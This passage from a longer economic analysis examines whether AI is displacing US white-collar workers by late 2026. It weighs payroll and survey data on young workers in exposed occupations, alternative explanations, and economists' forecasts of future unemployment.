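Their preferred supplement is an employment subsidy or a cut in labour taxes, which lowers employers' costs and inflation while supporting workers' incomes. If that combination kept spending up, weak demand would no longer be a reason to slow automation. A strong job market would reduce but not eliminate the problems of people who can't borrow, or who give up while waiting to retrain, so those problems are a stronger reason for a slower pace. An employment subsidy would help with them too. Like an automation tax, it narrows the cost gap between a person and a machine, but the government wouldn't have to work out which tasks a machine had done.

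## Is displacement visible in US data up to late 2026?

US data up to late 2026 show no wave of white-collar job losses. They do show employers hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI does the most work, and economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### The national figures

The jobs report of 4 December 2026 put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November. Payrolls fell by 6,000, whereas analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and Rainey reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. According to the Bureau, the payroll survey can reliably detect only monthly changes of about 122,000 or more, so it cannot reliably distinguish a loss of 6,000 from no change. The losses were mostly in hands-on work. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, while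 health care, manufacturing and construction grew.

The table uses figures from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's series.

| | November 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.7% | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Growth in hourly pay over 12 months | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

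Unemployment fell by half a point over the year, but the share of adults with a job also fell, by slightly less. Part of the drop in labor force participation comes from revised population estimates that the Bureau introduced with the January figures, when the participation rate fell by 0.3 points. Since then the share of adults with a job has hardly changed, so almost all of the fall in unemployment came from a smaller share of adults looking for work. If participation had stayed at its January level, the same number of jobs would have meant an unemployment rate of about 4.5 percent. An ageing population lowers participation a little every year, so this isn't evidence of displacement, but it does mean that the 4.0 percent unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is.

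Employers are neither hiring nor firing much, a situation that Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, calls "low hire, low fire". In October, hires were 3.4 percent of employment and layoffs were 1.0 percent, which Irwin describes as near historic lows, while 2.1 percent of workers quit. This benefits people who have jobs but makes it hard to find a first one. Openings rose by 214,000 nationally. They rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, so they fell on net in other industries.

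Hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7 percent. The task models predict weak pay growth if employers need fewer people, but pay can also lag prices when inflation picks up and employers are slow to match it.

Total employment in the industries that make up the narrow count of white-collar work grew from August to October 2026, though some of them lost jobs. Information companies cut 33,000 jobs and financial companies cut 13,000, while professional and business services added 108,000, according to the Bureau's jobs report for October. Professional and business services has added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

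### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is already displacing some workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age and occupation using monthly data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. The estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a struggling software company cutting every kind of job at once.

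The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 percent. The gap is measured relative to employment growth in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. For example, if both groups started with 100 young people and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap means that the exposed group now has about 89 people instead of 110.

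The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks. Where people mostly use AI to help them, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Base pay has barely moved. These findings are consistent with firms leaving vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing workers, as one would expect in the early stages of automation.

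Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement, but a 19 percent employment gap among young workers in the affected occupations would be too small to see at that scale. If 3 million young people now worked in those occupations (a guess for illustration), the gap would mean about 700,000 missing jobs. That is 0.4 percent of the labour force, and many of the people who would have held those jobs would be working elsewhere.

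They also caution that the gap shrinks after controlling for education, that some of the occupations were already following different trends before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

Government records show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. In the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. This is some of the first evidence on reabsorption as well as displacement. Some graduates who would have gone into exposed work apparently found other jobs at lower pay, much as the youngest would-be telephone operators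 did in the 1920s and 1930s.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, using their measure of the tasks people actually do with Claude. Unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers did not clearly rise after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, compared with the roughly 30 percent of workers who had no exposure. But workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022. That drop was only just statistically significant, and they found nothing similar among older workers.

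### Studies that find no effect

The summer of 2026 should have been a good test of whether displacement is visible, because graduates enter the job market in June, July and August, and their unemployment rate in those months is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had feared that the class of 2026 would face the worst unemployment in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines whether it did.

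One analysis of Current Population Survey data compared unemployment in summer 2026 with the previous four summers. It found no statistically significant evidence that unemployment had risen faster for recent graduates (people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer studying) than for older graduates or for young people without degrees.

Fairlie and Wu also calculated a wider unemployment rate that includes "sidelined" graduates, who say they want a job but aren't actively searching. This rate is nearly two points higher than the group's standard rate, but it did not jump in 2026 either. The only pattern they found was some tendency for unemployment in 2026 to be higher in occupations that people can do remotely. That could reflect AI, since remote work is mostly done on a computer, or employers sending the work abroad.

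The study is careful, but only a few of the roughly 60,000 households in the survey include a recent graduate, so a rise of a point or so could easily go unnoticed. It also measures only whether graduates have work, not what kind. An accounting graduate who ends up managing a coffee shop counts as employed, and the lower pay shows up only in other sources, such as the Census Bureau's earnings data.

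The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies the whole workforce. As Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains, the lab reasons that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the mix of occupations would shift away from those most at risk. Its first analysis covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a stable labour market. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the latest analysis, published on 14 October 2026, found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, and no clear link between the arrival of AI and changes in the mix of occupations.

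That result and the payroll results can both be right. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of any occupation, so if employers hire fewer of them but still need the experienced staff, the occupation's total barely changes for years. The Yale figures are good evidence against large losses among existing workers, but they provide little evidence about the people who would have joined them.

Wage studies are no more consistent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. The ADP payroll study found the reverse, that employment adjusted and base pay did not. The Apollo effect is largest among service workers and the lowest paid, and absent among top earners, which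 is odd for a technology used mainly in offices. Pay for low-wage work also rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, so a slowdown after 2023 might have happened anyway. The ADP study deserves more weight on this point because it uses monthly records on individuals.

Fairlie and Wu cite four recent studies, including the ADP paper, that find sizeable declines in exposed occupations, and four that find limited effects or favour other explanations.

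### The missing 1.5 million jobs

According to Irwin and Brown, the Burning Glass Institute estimated that white-collar industries as a whole would have had about 33.4 million jobs in late 2026 if they had followed their 2005–19 growth trend. The actual number was 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The institute and its partner, RAISE US, say employers never hired the roughly 1.5 million missing workers.

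Less than half of the shortfall is therefore a fall in employment. Most of the rest is growth that didn't happen, and its size depends on the assumed trend. If the trend is 300,000 more jobs a year, roughly how fast these industries grew between 2005 and 2019, it would have reached about 32.4 million jobs in April 2023. Employers had 32.6 million people that month, so they were slightly overstaffed relative to the trend. Since then they have cut 700,000 jobs, while the trend has risen by about another million.

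Extending the 2005–19 trend also assumes that the labour force still grows as it did then, and it no longer does. Slower labour force growth can't fully explain the shortfall, because other industries added 4.4 million workers over the same period. But there is no shortfall on the wide count of white-collar work. The shares given earlier imply about 104 million white-collar workers in October 2026, nearly 2 million more than the 2025 average, although a single month's household survey figures are noisy and the population estimates changed in between.

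The institute's second finding bears more directly on AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is small. If 40 in every 100 postings were normally entry-level, a drop of this size would leave 37 to 39. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also reports the first effects in postings.

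### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Three other explanations could account for the same facts, and the Burning Glass report concedes the first two of them.

Between March 2022 and mid-2023, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5 percent. Technology, finance and consulting firms depend on cheap borrowing and on clients willing to invest, so they would have cut hiring even without AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still links weak hiring to elevated rates and inflation.

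Many of the same firms had also hired far more people than usual in 2021 and 2022, when demand for online services boomed. A firm with too many junior analysts can correct this by not recruiting any for two years. That would produce low hiring, few layoffs and a gap concentrated among the young, just as automation would.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to fall in the spring of 2022, at least half a year before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the decline, and even after its release, the early models were too unreliable to replace many people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that until December 2025, AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Google and Andreessen both have an interest in AI's reputation, but the dates are easy to check.

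Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 and tested these explanations in the August revision. The gap remains when they control for remote work and for each occupation's exposure to rising interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring was worst. It has also kept widening since August 2025, although the Fed's target rate, now 3.75 to 4 percent, is well below its peak. If high rates were the main cause, the gap would probably have started closing by now, unless employers respond to rates with a very long delay.

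They concede that some trends diverged before generative AI. The job market for young graduates had been weakening long before that. Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that the unemployment gap between young graduates and young people with only a high school education had narrowed to its smallest since the late 1970s, mainly because graduates' job-finding rate had been falling for decades (cited by All4Ed, an education advocacy group, 2026).

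Exposed occupations employ mostly graduates, so this long decline probably explains why the payroll gap shrinks after controlling for education. But the control may also remove some of AI's real effect. If AI is reducing demand for graduates in general, comparing graduates only with one another will hide that.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a different objection. Unemployment has also risen over the last three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to do exposed work, and 85 percent of young graduates are in occupations that have grown strongly. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of weakness in the youth job market as a whole. It is weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because graduates who can't get office jobs compete for other work with people who have no degree, which could explain some of the rise in non-graduates'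 unemployment.

Interest rates and over-hiring probably explain most of the fall in white-collar hiring in 2022 and 2023. They are a less convincing explanation for the widening since the summer of 2025, when AI was improving quickly and spreading. In a May 2026 survey, two-thirds of Texas firms said they used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier. AI is the most likely reason for at least part of the recent widening, but nobody has yet shown this with a comparison that rules out other causes.

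### Why unemployment would show it last

When an employer cuts jobs by not replacing people who leave, unemployment can rise by less than the number of jobs cut. Suppose a bank has 100 analysts, 12 leave every year, and it normally hires 12 graduates to replace them. If it stops hiring, after a year it has 88 analysts and has laid off nobody. Of the 12 graduates it would have hired, perhaps seven take other jobs, some at lower pay, two stay in education, and three look for work, which adds three people to unemployment.

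New claims for unemployment benefits would miss even those three, because people who have never worked usually can't claim. That limits what we can conclude from the record low in claims that Goldman Sachs cites. The unemployment rate would start to rise noticeably only when firms wanted to cut staff faster than people were leaving, or when the jobs absorbing the extra graduates filled up. The earlier attrition calculation suggests that a hiring freeze across all white-collar employers could last about a year before reaching the first of these limits, and would cut white-collar employment by about 7 percent.

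The first signs would therefore come from hiring. The table lists the series roughly in the order in which they should respond.

| Series | Latest reading | Sign of faster displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely | 3–8% below average, year to June 2026 | Falls further while other industries hold steady |
| Employment of people aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | 19% gap, June 2026 | Gap widens faster, then appears among workers over 25 |
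| Openings in finance and in professional services | Up 270,000 in October 2026 | Fall for several months in a row |
| Hires rate, all industries | 3.4% in October 2026 | Falls while the layoff rate stays low |
| Unemployed people looking for a first job | 778,000 in October 2026 | Rises from one year to the next |
| Unemployment rate of graduates aged 25 and over | 2.6% in October 2026 | Rises relative to the rate for non-graduates |
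| Layoff rate, all industries | 1.0% in October 2026 | Rises in white-collar industries first |

Only the first two readings look like displacement. The openings figure is evidence against it, though firms sometimes advertise jobs they don't fill. New entrants were 11 percent of the unemployed in October, and their number ranged from 702,000 to 818,000 within three months, so a single month's change means little. The most significant development would be the payroll gap spreading to workers in their thirties and forties, because employers would then be doing without experienced workers as well as beginners. That would suggest general displacement rather than only a harder start to a career.

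### How much these data say about full automation

The data rule out a rapid transition already under way. Losing all white-collar jobs within ten years at an even pace would remove about 860,000 jobs a month, seven times the smallest change the payroll survey can reliably detect. Hiring elsewhere could not mask a loss that large. The "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues is much harder to exclude. It removes about 4 million white-collar jobs by 2030, or roughly 95,000 a month. A loss of that size would be indistinguishable from noise in any one month, and job growth elsewhere could offset it.

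The actual decline has been far slower than in either case. The decline of 700,000 jobs since April 2023 averages about 17,000 a month. At that pace, the 32 million jobs in the narrow count would take about 160 years to disappear, even if AI had caused the whole decline.

But an S-shaped curve always starts slowly, so the pace so far is a poor guide to the peak pace. Suppose AI did cause the whole decline, which is about 2 percent of the jobs in the narrow count. If automation takes ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of jobs, half would be gone about nine years from now. If it takes twenty years, half would be gone in about eighteen. Both curves start from the same 2 percent today, but losses would at first grow by more than half each year on the fast curve and by about a quarter on the slow one. After three more years, 7 percent of the jobs would be gone on the fast curve and 4 percent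 on the slow one, a difference easily visible in payroll data.

The data show much less about reabsorption. The young people whom AI may have displaced so far are few, flexible and looking for work in an economy with unemployment near 4 percent. Even so, graduates in the most exposed majors earned 13 percent less. The 2026 data don't show how a 50-year-old accountant would manage if a million others were looking for the same jobs in the same month.

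## What do economists expect, and why do they disagree?

Most economists expect AI to improve quickly and unemployment to change little. Few of their forecasts concern full automation, because hardly anyone has asked them about it.

### The most detailed survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished it. Only two of the economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the paper gives extra weight to the experienced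 and North American ones.

Respondents gave a probability to each of three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a professional.

| Scenario | Office work | Physical work | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | 38.6% |
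| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and could replace most customer service teams | Robotaxis drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | No freelance programmer, paralegal, bookkeeper or call-centre agent outperforms AI | Robots do housework and fix the plumbing faster than most people | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 percent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. These estimates may already be too low. METR's longest time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate, well past the programming level in the slow scenario, though answers to METR's tasks are easier to check than work for a client. A similar panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

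The next table gives the economists' median forecasts. The "overall" columns reflect everything they believe about AI and the rest of the economy, and the "rapid" columns show what they forecast if the rapid scenario happens.

| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 61.8% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
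| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour share, business outside farming | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| White-collar share of the labour force (narrow count) | 20.4% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 20% |

Even after rapid AI progress, the economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent. They expect labor force participation to fall as people stop working and stop looking for jobs.

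Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050. They subtract the labour force participation rate that economists expect after rapid AI progress, 55 percent, from the 59.2 percent they expect after slow progress. Among about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is 11 million people, which they round down. The figure includes anyone who leaves the labour force because they can afford to stop working. It also depends on a small sample. Before Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers, the median forecast for 2050 after rapid progress was 58 percent rather than 55, a difference of about 8 million people.

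Ten million people over 25 years is about as many as full automation in ten years would displace in a single year. The economists instead expect white-collar industries to employ about the same share of the labour force in 2050 as now, even if AI matches the best bookkeepers and paralegals by 2030. They were told in the survey instructions that law, custom and slow integration could keep firms from using AI's capabilities. In their written explanations, they most often mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. An ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power came next. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the historical charts on the survey screen may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

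The uncertainty around these medians is large. The economists' typical 80 percent range for labour force participation in 2050 after rapid progress is 45.5 to 61 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. At the low end, the labour force would have roughly 45 million fewer people than at today's participation rate.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham, an economist now at METR, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this. The economists had given ranges as well as best guesses, so the researchers could pool the forecasts and divide their total variance into four parts.

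| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about the economy, for a given pace of AI | 78.7% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy, for a given pace of AI | 16.1% | 25.3% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own doubt about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

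Economists who agreed about how fast AI will progress would still typically differ by about 4 percentage points in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Disagreement about AI's progress accounts for only about 0.3 points. For example, if two economists both think rapid progress would lower participation by 4 points, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 20 percent, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 points.

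The method probably understates how much the pace of AI matters. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the overall and rapid forecasts, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides any difference between the forecasts for those two. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid in 2030 and another AI far more capable, and the method counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy.

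Even so, a comparison between groups supports their conclusion. The AI experts put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 62 percent, and the economists put it at 61 percent. But if progress is rapid, the AI experts expected annual growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 8 percent in 2050, while the economists expected 3.5 and 6 percent. Cunningham may still be right about the most extreme forecasters, whom the survey may not have reached.

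### Two polls with simpler questions

In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by each respondent's confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed (*Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, Chicago Booth Review, 2026). Eric Maskin of Harvard commented that many jobs would surely disappear, but that nobody yet knows how many new ones there will be.

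The panel was more willing to forecast lower pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 13 percent disagreed. Acemoglu was uncertain, because he sees little evidence of harm to skilled workers outside programming. He expects AI to displace customer service staff, and thinks displaced skilled workers may adapt better than less skilled workers and take jobs from them. If so, white-collar automation would leave some people unemployed who never had white-collar jobs.

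The *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 economists a less precise question for *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026), published in June. Bharat Chandar, one of the 16 and a co-author of the ADP payroll study, describes the answers in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. All of them expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain. The five who expected a loss were Chandar, Acemoglu, Restrepo, Rebecca Henderson and Justin Wolfers. They also all said AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them and would reduce demand for white-collar jobs.

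The question gave no clear time horizon, so the economists may have had different ones in mind. Chandar was thinking about 50 years, and suspects that "no change" often meant a small or uncertain change. Acemoglu's other forecasts suggest a net loss of at most a few percent of jobs within five years.

Chandar expects AI to reduce employment mainly by raising income from capital, so that fewer people want jobs, rather than through layoffs. Suppose AI makes a couple's investments pay $80,000 a year. They can live on that, so one of them may stop working, which economists call an income effect. Doubling their hourly pay would also give them a reason to work more, because each extra hour would earn more (a substitution effect). Income from capital has no substitution effect. Chandar's argument depends on ordinary households owning capital or receiving payments from the government. In the short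 run, Chandar sees a risk that displaced workers adjust too slowly.

### Amodei's forecast and how it changed

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment comes from outside economics. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0 percent, and about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed for it to reach 10 percent.

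Amodei's two forecasts, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, are consistent only if very few displaced workers find other jobs. No official count of entry-level white-collar jobs exists, but if they are a fifth of the 102 million white-collar jobs, half of them is about 10 million. Losing those jobs would raise unemployment to 10 percent if everyone displaced kept looking for work and no one found it. Reaching 20 percent would take about 27 million more unemployed people. That exceeds the roughly 20 million entry-level jobs, so experienced staff would have to lose their jobs too. Of the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, only the extreme one reaches Amodei's range by 2030.

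Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Fortune*. In January 2026, in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May he was more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. But employment would hold steady only if customers bought about ten times as much of the work.

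In June he warned again that AI might cause lasting job losses whatever the response, because it replicates human thinking so broadly, according to Business Today (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he proposed better data on displacement, incentives for employers to keep workers, and a universal basic income if demand for labour falls permanently. Anthropic also writes in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that some displacement may be unavoidable, but that it can't say how much.

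In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in an essay that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, only weaker hiring of young workers. McCrory's explanation is that AI is still uneven. No occupation in the government's database has all its tasks done by Claude, and people who know their field get better results from it.

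McCrory doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027. He and Amodei could both be right, because unemployment barely differs between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios before 2028. McCrory also accepts that growth could become explosive if AI automated innovation, though he doesn't expect that soon.

### Berger's case against lasting mass unemployment

The labour market analyst Guy Berger takes the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and lasting longer. But he expects heavy gross disruption, with falling pay and costly moves for many workers. He expects this to take years and probably decades, with individual occupations changing quickly at different times, and he thinks the unemployment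 rate will still depend mostly on recessions.

Berger focuses mainly on demand, arguing that people who forecast both very fast growth and mass unemployment rarely explain who will buy the extra output or what it will be. If people spend their new wealth on things that need human work, employers will hire.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, demand for builders and carers is strong, but unemployment is high among office workers who can't take those jobs. Berger's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a permanent shortage of work than to doubt a long and painful transition. A transition that lasted more than five years would still meet his definition of persistent mass unemployment, so his forecast also depends on displacement being slow or staggered.

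Berger also advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, expressed similar uncertainty but more urgency. They signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Acemoglu and Korinek both signed, although Acemoglu expects modest job losses and Korinek doubts that new tasks would protect workers. According to AP, the statement lists large-scale job displacement among the risks but gives no probability.

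### Four measurable disagreements

*Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, an article in Transformer, attributes the disagreement to differing views on how capable AI will become and how quickly firms will use it. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also includes how strongly and quickly the economy creates jobs. Economists can measure most of these factors if they divide them into smaller questions.

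The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect generative AI to assist with 10 percent of work hours in 2030, or 24 percent after rapid progress, up from about 3 percent in 2024. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, people or firms use AI for 12 percent of all work in the substantial case and 30 percent in the extreme one. The measures differ, but the figures are surprisingly close. The unemployment forecasts are further apart, at 6 percent after rapid progress in the survey and 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario. Much of that gap may come from how people use AI. In the extreme scenario, 90 percent of use is automation, whereas the survey asked about hours in which AI assists a person. Surveys of AI use would be more informative if they asked how often AI does a whole task in place of a person.

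**Ease of changing occupation.** In 2010–19, about 19 percent of the unemployed white-collar workers who found jobs moved to other kinds of work. Optimists' forecasts depend on that share rising as displacement grows, but pessimists expect it to fall. The economists in the survey estimate that if progress is rapid, giving displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years of retraining would raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point. This would offset nearly half of the 2.2 points by which they expect participation to be lower under rapid progress than under slow progress.

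Most of the forecasts assume that people will keep new kinds of work for a while, but Korinek doubts this. One test is how many years pass before software takes over a new kind of work, and whether that time is getting shorter.

Economists also disagree about how much more of a service customers will buy as AI makes it cheaper. Programming is the best early test because AI already does so much of it. Berger notes that software developers' share of US employment rose over the year to October 2026. That supports economists who expect customers to buy much more, but it comes from a job in which people still do part of the work.
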